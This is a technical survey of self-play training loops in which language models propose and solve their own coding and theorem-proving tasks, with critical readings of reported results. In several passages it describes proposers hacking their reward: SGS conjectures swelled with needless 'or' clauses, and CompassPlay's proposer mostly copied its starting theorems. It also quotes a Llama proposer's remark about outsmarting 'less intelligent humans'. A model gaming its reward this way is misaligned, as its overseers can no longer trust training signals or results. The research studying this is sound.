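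Starting from the coding model, Absolute Zero scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the 48.6 of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model at the time, which had trained on 57,000 collected problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general 7B model, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the same model. Absolute Zero did beat the systems trained on collected problems that also started from the coding model, which scored between 41.5 and 44.3.

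Small differences here mean little because two of the mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and each model gave one answer per problem. One more correct answer on either benchmark raises the mathematics average by more than half a point.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the general 7B model with parts of the system removed. The score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when the proposer was not trained, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw past tasks in its prompt, and to 43.3 when the solver trained only on deduction. Showing the proposer past tasks and training the solver on a mix of tasks therefore mattered more than training the proposer.

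*CompassPlay* later reran the system on the 7B coding model. Three runs with a trained proposer averaged 56.9 on coding, compared with 55.0 for a single run that trained only the solver. On mathematics, the averages were 47.7 and 48.0, respectively. The proposer and solver shared weights, so the "untrained" proposer still changed as the solver learned.

### Ideas that didn't help

Zhao and colleagues describe several changes that failed. They required new programs to call earlier ones to make the tasks harder, but the model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result. Extra rewards for complicated or varied code made no significant difference. Starting from human-written programming problems raised coding scores at first, but they levelled off at about the same point as without them, and mathematics scores ended lower.

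They also removed the comments from the programs, expecting this to make the tasks more useful because comments often explained what the code did. Performance dropped substantially. They suggest that comments act as hints, which make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

Some programs contained global variables that gave away the answer, and removing those lowered performance too. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the solver worked it out. *Tempo-Zero*, which applies execution-based checking to questions about video, has a similar problem because a solver can often guess a multiple-choice answer from a few isolated frames. Its solver must also cite the events that decide the answer, and a program compares these with the recorded events.

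While proposing a task, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer's instructions call for hard puzzles, so this is weak evidence of anything more than an odd reading of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call it an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need human oversight.

### Do the questions get harder?

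The pass rate during training depends on both the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the solver, so it can stay steady even as the questions get harder. To separate the two, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* collected 800 deduction questions from different points in a training run and had the same two models answer each one eight times: the trained 7B model and the coding model it started from. Questions from later in training had lower pass rates and drew longer answers, so the proposer had learned to write harder ones. The trained model's answer length also varied more with difficulty than the original model's did.

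Harder questions didn't clearly extend the range of problems the model could solve. The researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better than the original models at small k but worse at large k, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

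The paper also proves a stronger theorem, that the loop can never produce a correct answer that the original model gave zero probability. The proof treats each update as reweighting the answers the model already gives, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so the theorem rules out very little in practice.

A second version covers answers whose probability starts below a small threshold. It shows that one update can multiply their total probability by at most a constant. But if that constant is greater than 1, the bound grows with every step and may rule out almost nothing after hundreds of steps, so it doesn't follow that their probability stays negligible. Real updates also change weights that all questions share, so practice on one question can raise the probability of an answer the model never sampled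 for another question.

The model's outputs also became less varied during training. Variety fell more slowly when the proposer received no updates, probably because the shared weights were then under less pressure to change.

### Seven runs with and without the filter

Absolute Zero relies on execution in two places: to reject bad tasks and to mark the solver's answers. *Survive or Collapse* tested which of these keeps the loop stable. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, in both roles, on one type of task: predicting the output of a Python program. They varied three things:

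- **The filter.** When it was on, a task entered training only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any proposal that the system could parse got in.
- **The solver's reward.** It came either from matching the true output or from agreement, meaning the share of 16 sampled answers that were the same as this one.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was always 1 − p, but p measured how often the solver matched either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed, which could be false.

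They then repeated the experiment in a small language invented for the purpose, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. For instance, with x = 2 and y = 5, ADD(x, MAX(y, 3)) gives 7. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the small language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's p measured against | Python | Small language |
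|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter learned, including one in which neither reward used the true output, while every run without it fell below 0.01. The results split the same way on two other tests, predicting inputs and writing programs. The table reports no repeated runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

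### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers can converge on a wrong one. Suppose ten of its 16 answers to a question are A and six are B. Each A earns 10/16 and each B earns 6/16. Under GRPO, each A has an advantage of about +0.77 and each B about −1.29, the same as if a majority vote set the rewards, so A becomes more common whether or not it is right. Once all 16 answers are A, they all earn the same reward, so training on them doesn't move the solver toward a different answer.

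The researchers measured this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the filter, the difference reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, so nearly all the answers agreed and were wrong.

The filter doesn't change this reward, so it must work by changing the tasks. The researchers found that bad tasks can earn the solver more reward than good ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. When a program has one definite output, correct calculations all give the same value and errors tend to give different ones, so the answers that agree are more often correct. This fits the previous section's finding that R-Zero's solver learned more after a stronger model repaired the invalid questions.

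A solver rewarded for the true output collapsed on Python for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because it depended on the order of a set or on how Python displayed a decimal number. The recorded "true" output was then only one of several possible outputs, so the reward carried little information. An uninformative reward explains why the solver stopped learning better than it explains why accuracy dropped from 0.14 to almost zero, so the solver must also have learned something harmful from these tasks.

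The small language separates the two causes because its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for the true output did not collapse there, scoring 0.50 and 0.58, close to the original 0.53. The solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. So the paper's broad claim that no reward is enough without a filter holds for Python but not for the small language. The loop needs tasks with one definite answer, and a filter is one way to get them.

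The test on the small language has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains of seven to ten points with the filter are less certain.

### Why a truthful proposer made things worse

On Python, with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the proposer's own claim. Both runs ended near zero. This is surprising because one would expect a proposer with access to the true output to slow a collapse.

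The researchers' explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner programs, and the solver's answers converge most easily on clean programs, so a false consensus forms sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the runs that used the filter, where the same two rewards produced a good solver even though the filter lets in only clean programs. Clean programs therefore can't be enough to cause the collapse, and the bad tasks that enter alongside them must play some part.

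The results in the small language don't give the finding much support either. The run whose proposer had access to the truth ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the run with access collapsed less. The effect could be real on Python, but establishing it would take repeated runs.

### Loosening the filter by degrees

A real filter will sometimes let in a bad task. To see how much this matters, the researchers admitted each failed task with probability ε, which ranged from 0 (the strict filter) to 1 (no filter). They rewarded the solver for agreement and used the proposer's claimed output to compute the proposer's reward.

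At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but was 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The gap on the training tasks therefore widened well before test accuracy collapsed, though only someone with access to the true outputs could have seen this warning sign.

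A broader test that mixed this skill with others hid the failure. At ε = 0.40, the model scored 0.329 on that test, slightly above its 0.313 at the start of training, although it had almost completely lost the skill it was training on. With the strict filter, it scored 0.619.

ε isn't the share of bad tasks in the training data, which also depends on how many proposals fail. If half of them fail, letting in 5% of the failures makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad. If nine in ten fail, it makes about 31% bad. A proposer that drifts towards invalid programs can therefore turn a small leak into a large one.

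In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. Accuracy fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 under the strict filter, and was 0.481 at step 500. They conclude that loosening the filter is harmful even after a stable start. But the run that used ε = 0.05 from the beginning ended at 0.668. Either loosening the filter partway through does more harm than starting with it loose, or results vary a lot between runs, in which case the exact thresholds are unreliable.

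Under the strict filter, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks were coming in, then more slowly as the solver reused old ones, and stopped rising after about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data. The researchers attribute this shortage to the need for tasks at the solver's level of difficulty, and loosening the validity check didn't help. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

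### Checking every input at once

Running a program on one input shows only what it returns for that input, so it can't establish that a program the solver wrote is right for all inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the example of a task to test whether a number is prime, where the only check is that the program returns "true" for 3. A program that tests whether the number equals 3 would pass. Absolute Zero's induction tasks have the same weakness, although five hidden inputs make it harder to exploit.

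Formal verification closes this gap. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, an ordinary coding test asks for a program that passes a finite set of checks, while verified code consists of a program, a specification of what it must do and a proof that it does so. The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list could have three parts:

1. The list is not empty.
2. No number in the list is greater than the result.
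3. The result is in the list.

The first part is a condition on the input, and the other two are conditions on the output. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the proposer writes specifications for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. The solver attempts each specification ten times, writing both the program and the proof. The proposer's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to the solver through its prompt. The prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest pass rate, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level.

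The solver learns only from accepted attempts. Unless Verus itself has a bug, the checker never accepts a program that breaks its specification. But it can reject a correct program whose proof is incomplete. GRPO would count that rejection as a wrong answer and make the correct program less likely. The researchers instead fine-tune the original model in each round to imitate one accepted solution per specification, so a mistaken rejection loses a training example but doesn't train the solver against a correct program.

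They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, starting from 274 specifications. The table shows how often its first attempt succeeded on two other sets of problems, averaged over five runs.

| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original specifications only | 10.99% | 10.99% |
| With new specifications from the proposer | 25.25% | 16.18% |
| With new specifications, but no check on solutions | 11.31% | 7.75% |

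Most or all of the benefit came from checking solutions. The difficulty labels mattered much less, perhaps because the proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. Its specifications had an average pass rate of 0.55 when it was asked for easy ones and 0.36 when it was asked for hard ones. Removing the labels lowered the average over nine measures from 43.3 to 40.9. Showing the proposer the same fixed examples every time lowered the nine-measure average to 38.7.

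In a second setting, the loop started from the test specifications without their solutions. The headline 9.6-fold improvement comes from this setting, where the method scored 36.78% on MBPP, compared with 3.83% for a solver trained without new specifications. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a baseline that only prompts a model with 50 examples scored 6.48%.

Spreading the same number of new specifications over more rounds also helped. With a total of 1,000 new specifications, success on the original 274 problems was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five. Five rounds also give the solver more attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

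Formal checking has several drawbacks. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications the proposer wrote were valid, and without an automatic check to remove the invalid ones, the solver's attempts would have needed about 2.1 times as much computation. The solver must also write proofs, which is so hard that the trained model still failed on most of the MBPP and HumanEval problems. Finally, the method applies only to tasks that a person or model can state in a formal language.

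The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. If the example above left out its third part, a program could ignore the list and always return the largest number the computer can store. If a specification sets a condition that no input can meet, every program satisfies it. The check on new specifications wouldn't catch either problem, because it tests whether a specification is well formed, not whether its requirements are useful.

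## Self-Guided Self-Play: conjectures for a theorem prover

Lean, the counterpart to Verus in mathematics, is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is usually a list of tactics, small programs that each carry out a step such as simplifying an equation or splitting a problem into cases. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, which a small program called the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. A solver that trains on accepted proofs therefore avoids R-Zero's main problem, which is that a wrong answer can earn a reward by being popular.

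But Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof. The statement "if x is above 2 and below 1, then x = 17" is trivial to prove because no x meets its condition, much like a Verus specification that no input can meet. "Either 2 + 2 = 4 or every prime number is odd" is also trivial to prove, because its first half is true. A proposer can write endless statements like these, and a solver that practises on them may get no better at the theorems people care about.

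### STP: theorems the solver can barely prove

*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) trains one model both to write conjectures and to prove them. It starts from LeanWorkbook, which contains about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical text, without proofs. In each round, the proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof used, and writes a related conjecture. The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement it hasn't yet proved. STP limits the number of conjectures so that they take up at most half of the attempts.

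One seed theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. From this, the proposer conjectured that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques. Another conjecture was that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. This is true but oddly weak, because the remainder is 0. Dong and Ma call it unusual, though they think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

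The proposer learns by imitating its own best conjectures. To count as one of these, a conjecture must pass two tests and a filter:

- The solver must prove it in at least one and at most eight of the 32 attempts, a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 1/4.
- The proof must use the lemma that the proposer received.
- It must not be among the least "elegant" 20% of the remaining conjectures. The score for elegance is the length of the shortest proof divided by the length of the statement, so the filter removes long statements with short proofs.

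The last rule is limited because it removes a fifth of the conjectures whether the batch is good or bad. If most of a batch is convoluted, most of the convoluted conjectures remain.

In early runs, the conjectures drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when the seeds came from other fields. To keep the conjectures varied, Dong and Ma match each unproved statement to the most similar conjecture, as measured by the model's internal representations. They give more weight to conjectures with more matches, up to a cap that stops any one conjecture from dominating.

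After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from a different system that trained only on its own proofs of existing statements. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because many of the translated statements are false or lack a condition. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 couldn't be proved.

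Training on the existing statements alone had stalled because the solver rarely proved any of those that remained. At one point in a parallel experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, the solver made 2.5 million attempts at the statements it hadn't yet proved, and only 131 succeeded. It proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures, so these gave it far more to learn from.

The benefit extended to problems outside the training set. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal language, the final model proved 61.2% with 128 attempts per problem, compared with 58.3% for an otherwise similar model whose final training left out the proofs of conjectures. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when such a loop can enlarge the set of theorems a solver can prove.

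### A conjecture for every unsolved theorem

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that such loops stall in long runs because the proposer learns to hack its reward by finding statements that are hard to prove only because they are needlessly complicated. The two main changes in their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), are to aim each conjecture at a particular theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and to add a judge of quality.

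In each round, the proposer sees the statement of each unsolved target theorem and writes a lemma or related theorem that should be easier to prove and useful for proving the target. The solver attempts each conjecture and each target eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, then rates each conjecture against its target.

The proposer's reward is the product of a difficulty term and the Guide's score. The difficulty term is 0 if the solver never proves the conjecture or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. As in Absolute Zero, using this formula with eight attempts per question favours questions that the solver gets right about one time in four.

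The Guide gives three ratings:

- relevance to the target, from 0 to 5
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4
- redundancy, which is 1 if the conjecture has premises it doesn't need and 0 if it doesn't

If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

which gives a maximum of 8.

Suppose the target is to prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ 1/3 whenever a + b + c = 1. A useful lemma is that ab + bc + ca ≤ a² + b² + c² for all real numbers. Squaring a + b + c = 1 gives a² + b² + c² + 2(ab + bc + ca) = 1. By the lemma, the left side is at most 3(a² + b² + c²), so the target follows.

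A convoluted version might read: "either ab + bc + ca ≤ a² + b² + c², or a³ = 7b, or abc = 12, or c is greater than a + 40." It is true for the same reason, but a solver might fail by working on the wrong clause. The table uses illustrative ratings and assumes that the solver proves every conjecture in two of eight attempts and that none is among the easiest 30%, so the difficulty term is always 0.75.

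| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The useful lemma | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| The same lemma with a needless premise | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| The convoluted version | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tidy theorem on an unrelated subject | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The system then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. If the highest reward is 7 and the lowest is 0, the useful lemma gets 0.75 and the convoluted one gets 0. The update makes each conjecture more likely in proportion to its rescaled reward.

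The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Relevance is only one term in a sum, so a neat but irrelevant theorem still earns more than half as much as the useful lemma. The rubric also gives a relevance of 0 to a conjecture that restates the target, but that conjecture could still score 3. In practice, the difficulty term should filter out most restatements, because the solver has never proved the target and will rarely prove a copy of it.

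### Why the solver doesn't use GRPO

The solver trains on accepted proofs of both targets and conjectures. Its update raises the probability of those proofs and ignores failed attempts. It also discards any problem on which more than half of the attempts succeeded. Bailey and colleagues call this update REINFORCE½, after REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.

They also tried CISPO, which computes advantages the way GRPO does but limits the size of its updates differently. With CISPO, adding the proposer made essentially no difference to the share of targets the solver could eventually prove.

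The reason is that the solver's entropy, a measure of how much its outputs vary, fell quickly under CISPO. The solver began giving nearly the same proof at every attempt. Eight near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so most pass rates were close to 0 or 1. The proposer gets no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning.

CISPO probably narrows the solver's output faster than REINFORCE½ because, like GRPO, it heavily penalizes a lone failure when most attempts succeed, while REINFORCE½ drops such problems. The solver's entropy still fell under REINFORCE½ when it trained only on the targets, but more slowly. Its entropy stayed stable when it also trained on conjectures.

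This result depends on how the two methods treat variety, and it doesn't rule out GRPO-style updates in general. Bailey and colleagues suggest that adding a reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the original model might make them work. R-Zero and Absolute Zero trained solvers with group-based or similar updates, though for far fewer steps.

### What the loop proved

The 3,323 target theorems came from a large set of competition-style problems that a model had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues first removed those that two existing provers found easy. To remove false statements, they had one of the provers try to prove each problem's negation and discarded the problems where it succeeded. They then took a random 5,000 of the remaining problems and dropped those that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged unsolvable. They told it to count theorems with contradictory premises as solvable,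 so the set may still contain some targets that are true only because their premises contradict each other.

The starting model was the 7-billion-parameter version of a prover from *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). The main measure was the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once during training. Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They tried three update rules for this baseline, tuned the learning rate of each, and kept the best, REINFORCE½. SGS reused that learning rate, so the baseline had at least as much tuning as SGS.

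SGS did better than the baseline throughout, and its estimated long-run solve rate was 7% higher. It passed the baseline's estimated long-run rate in fewer than 80 rounds. It also overtook STP after each system had generated about a million outputs.

SGS eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved, or about 130 theorems. This somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods, because Bailey and colleagues selected theorems that one particular baseline run had failed to prove, which set the baseline's score to zero. A second run of the same baseline would probably prove a few of them. SGS also had 8 million generations, while the baseline had 4 million.

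The most striking result is that after 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. But 6.3 million generations is about 1,900 per target, and the small model trained on these targets while the large one didn't. The result shows that long training on a fixed list of problems can make up for a large difference in model size on that list, but not that the small model is the better prover in general.

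The larger model was also no longer the strongest. It set a record in April 2025 by proving 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. By August, the 32-billion-parameter model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) had proved 43 problems from the Putnam university competition, while DeepSeek's model had proved 22 with the same number of attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a system from September 2025 that combined several models and proved 99.2% of miniF2F.

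### The fitted curve

The long-run solve rates are extrapolations. Bailey and colleagues fitted each run to an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of generations so far and R(C) is the cumulative solve rate. R₀ is the first observed solve rate, and A is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the number of generations at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how sharply it rises. With B = 1, for example, covering 90% of the distance takes nine times C_mid.

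They left out the first 100,000 generations, where progress was unusually fast, and chose A, C_mid and B to minimize the squared errors. To test the fit, they refitted the curve without the last 30% of the data, which lowered A by 1.6%. They also fitted it to 100 random halves of the data, and A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. They therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences of less than 1.1%.

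Even this warning may be too mild, because the test measures how much A depends on which points from a single run go into the fit, not how much it would change if the whole run were repeated. Comparing two runs also combines the errors in both estimates. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.1, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The 7% advantage over the baseline is still much larger than that.

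### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues ran three reduced versions of SGS on the same targets:

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Asymptote of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Asymptote of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than without the Guide, but better than the baseline |
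| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |

The version without the Guide hacked its reward. After about 4 million generations, nearly all of its conjectures had "or" in the conclusion, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to almost ten times the usual length. A likely reason is that a chain of alternatives is true if any one of them is, so it is easy to write a provable statement that still takes some luck to prove. With the Guide, the conjectures stayed close to the targets in length and form.

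During this collapse, the proposer produced more conjectures that were learnable by the usual standard of difficulty than the full system did, but the solver proved fewer targets. The version that saw no target also produced many difficult, provable conjectures, and they didn't help at all. This is strong evidence that a suitable pass rate isn't enough to make a question useful.

The Guide's own contribution is less clear. The difference between 67.1% and 65.5% is only about one standard deviation, counting the errors in both fits. The full system's lead at every point in training is stronger evidence. But it was already ahead before the flood of "or" statements, so unless that early lead was due to chance, the Guide must have done more than prevent this collapse.

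Showing the proposer a target made a clearer difference. Two versions without the Guide differ only in whether the proposer sees a target, and only the one with a target beat the baseline. Bailey and colleagues also found that the solver tended to train on more conjectures about a target as it came closer to proving that target. They see this as a sign that the conjectures act as stepping stones. The causation could also run the other way, since a solver that is close to proving a theorem will find related lemmas easier.

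### A proposer that never changes

Freezing the proposer is the simplest way to stop it from hacking its reward. The frozen version beat the baseline, so even an untrained proposer can write useful lemmas. But the solver gradually mastered the kinds of conjecture this proposer wrote, leaving fewer suitable ones, until the system was in effect training on the targets alone.

An earlier theorem prover, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, got strong results with a fixed proposer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can train on variants of that problem. A Gemini model, which is not updated, writes the variants from examples, and the system feeds promising ones back as starting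 points for more.

This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. On two sets of competition problems, training on these variants raised the solve rate by about 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips. The training took hundreds of chip-days per problem. AlphaProof can also use false variants, because its solver tries to disprove statements as well as prove them and learns from success at either. In SGS, a false conjecture earns no reward, and the solver doesn't learn from it.

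The frozen proposer in SGS was a 7-billion-parameter model with a single prompt, so its saturation doesn't show that every fixed proposer would saturate as soon. A stronger one whose instructions change from one request to the next may take much longer.

### Copying as another way to cheat

*CompassPlay* tested different rewards on the same 3,323 targets, using an adapted version of SGS. Its proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has already proved, as in STP. The new reward is higher the more closely two gradients point in the same direction. One is the change to the solver's weights that would make its proofs of the conjecture more likely, and the other is the change that would do the same for its proof of the starting theorem.

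The easiest way to match the starting theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were close copies. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% were exact copies except for changes in names and spacing. Copying is less of a problem for SGS because its proposer starts from unsolved theorems, whose copies are almost always too hard to earn a reward.

To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how much a conjecture's wording differs from the starting theorem's. The share of copies fell below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 when the reward was based only on difficulty. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, which saved 40% of the computing time.

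That saving rests on a difference of 21 theorems, or 0.6% of the targets, with one run per method. Progress is slow late in training, so a small lead in theorems becomes a large lead in rounds. The version that mostly copied also did no worse than the difficulty reward, averaging three theorems ahead over rounds 15 to 115. If a proposer can mostly copy without falling behind, then either its conjectures matter little in this setup or differences of this size are mostly noise.

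### How far the results reach

The Guide's human-written rubric specifically covers conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses, which the proposer fell into writing without it. A proposer in another field, or in a longer run, might develop a flaw that the rubric doesn't cover. The Guide's weights also stay fixed, and Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of lemma that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which conjectures were followed by a proof of the target. SOAR, a related system, rewards the proposer directly for measured gains in the solver's accuracy.

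Self-guidance also relies partly on another model. Before the loop begins, the Guide trains on 2,048 ratings written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. This training is meant to teach the Guide to format its ratings correctly, but the Guide may also pick up some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgment.

The main results all concern theorems that the solver was training on. This is the right measure for someone who wants proofs of a particular list of theorems, and Lean ensures that each proof is valid. Across the list, the solver's chance of proving a target within eight attempts also rose steadily, so the cumulative count of proved theorems didn't come from lucky finds alone. But a solver could improve in this way by learning techniques that suit these 3,323 problems and few others. Dong and Ma's gain on miniF2F makes wider improvement plausible, though it came from a different model and a different way of choosing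 conjectures.

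## A proof that conjecturing can enlarge what a prover can prove

In the experiments above, new conjectures sometimes helped a solver prove theorems that it couldn't prove otherwise, and sometimes made no difference. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, by Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li, proves that under certain conditions the number of theorems a solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Most theory of self-play concerns opponents in a game, but here the proposer and solver cooperate. The proposer doesn't need training, because it only takes random steps from one theorem to a similar one.

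### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li treat theorems as the nodes of a graph, in which lines called edges join some pairs of theorems. Let succ(x, f) be the pass rate of solver f on theorem x. An edge can join theorems x and y only if succ(x, f) and succ(y, f) are nearly equal for every solver f in a chosen class, such as all language models of one design. Two theorems joined by an edge are neighbours.

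A small instance of their example uses the powers of 2, which leave only 11 different remainders when divided by 23, in a repeating cycle that begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18. For each remainder, a theorem states that some power of 2 leaves it, and the 11 theorems form a ring in the same order. The exponent 5 proves the theorem for 9, and the exponents 4 and 6 prove its neighbours, the theorems for 16 and 18. A solver that can find the exponent for 9 can also handle 18, by stepping back to 9 and adding one to the exponent, so its pass rates on the two could well be close.

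### The assumptions and the loop

Let q be the pass rate at which a theorem counts as one the solver can prove, say 1/2 (the paper writes p for this). The result rests on five assumptions:

1. There is a starting distribution D₀ of theorems with known proofs, such as school problems.
2. Training works. Given enough random samples from any distribution D of theorems with known proofs, it produces a solver f that can prove all but a share ε of D. In symbols, P[succ(x, f) ≥ q] ≥ 1 − ε for x drawn from D. Training may fail to do this with a small probability δ.
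3. Neighbours are similarly hard: |succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ q/2 for every edge and every solver in the class.
4. A procedure N(x), the neighbour oracle, lists all the neighbours of any theorem x.
5. The graph is infinite and connected, each theorem has finitely many neighbours, and every finite set of theorems has enough edges leading out of it. Precisely, some constant κ satisfies deg(A) ≤ κ·|∂A| for every finite set A. Here deg(A) is the total number of neighbours, added up over the theorems in A, and |∂A| is the number of edges from A to the rest of the graph.

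The fifth assumption takes this form when the proposer picks each neighbour with equal probability. The paper also allows unequal probabilities if the proposer is reversible, meaning that each edge has the same weight in both directions.

In round t, the system trains a solver on the distribution D_t. It then draws a theorem from D_t and picks a random neighbour of that theorem. If the new solver's pass rate on the neighbour is below q/2, the system discards the neighbour. Otherwise, the solver makes attempts until the checker accepts a proof. The proved neighbours form D_{t+1}, the training distribution for the next round.

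The third assumption lets this process repeat. With q = 1/2, a solver that can prove a theorem will prove each of its neighbours at least a quarter of the time, so it needs at most four attempts on average. Training on the new proofs then raises the pass rate on most of these neighbours to 1/2, and the solver can go on to their neighbours in the same way.

### A tree and a line

Suppose every theorem has three neighbours and no path loops back, so the graph is an infinite tree. In a connected set of n theorems, the neighbour counts add up to 3n. This total counts each of the n − 1 edges inside the set twice, which leaves 3n − 2(n − 1) = n + 2 edges leading out. The ratio 3n/(n + 2) is always below 3, so κ = 3 satisfies the condition. A set in several pieces has more edges leading out, so its ratio is smaller.

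Suppose that the theorems form an infinite line. A run of n consecutive theorems has 2n neighbours in total, but only two edges lead out, one at each end. The ratio is n, so for any κ, a run longer than κ breaks the condition. After 100 random steps along the line, the proposer is within 20 steps of its starting point about 95% of the time, so it keeps returning to the same few dozen theorems.

The ring of remainders does not meet all five assumptions either, because it is finite and each theorem in it has only two neighbours. Chen and Li use it to illustrate the third and fourth assumptions, and give no example from real mathematics that meets all five.

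### How fast the number grows

Under these assumptions, the number of theorems that the solver can prove in round t is at least

c · [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t),

with probability at least 1 − (t + 1)δ. The constant c depends on the starting distribution and the graph, but not on t. If the loop starts from a single theorem and all theorems have the same number of neighbours, c is (1 − ε)². If the numbers differ, the result also requires an upper limit on them.

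The formal statement allows any error ε between 0 and 1, but it guarantees growth only if the bracketed fraction in the bound is above 1, which requires ε < 1/(2κ²).

For the tree, κ = 3, so ε must be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. At ε = 1%, the bound grows by about 10% per round and reaches roughly 12,000 theorems after 100 rounds. At ε = 5%, it grows by only 1.2% per round. A less connected graph requires a much smaller ε, below 0.5% when κ = 10. The number of training samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε².

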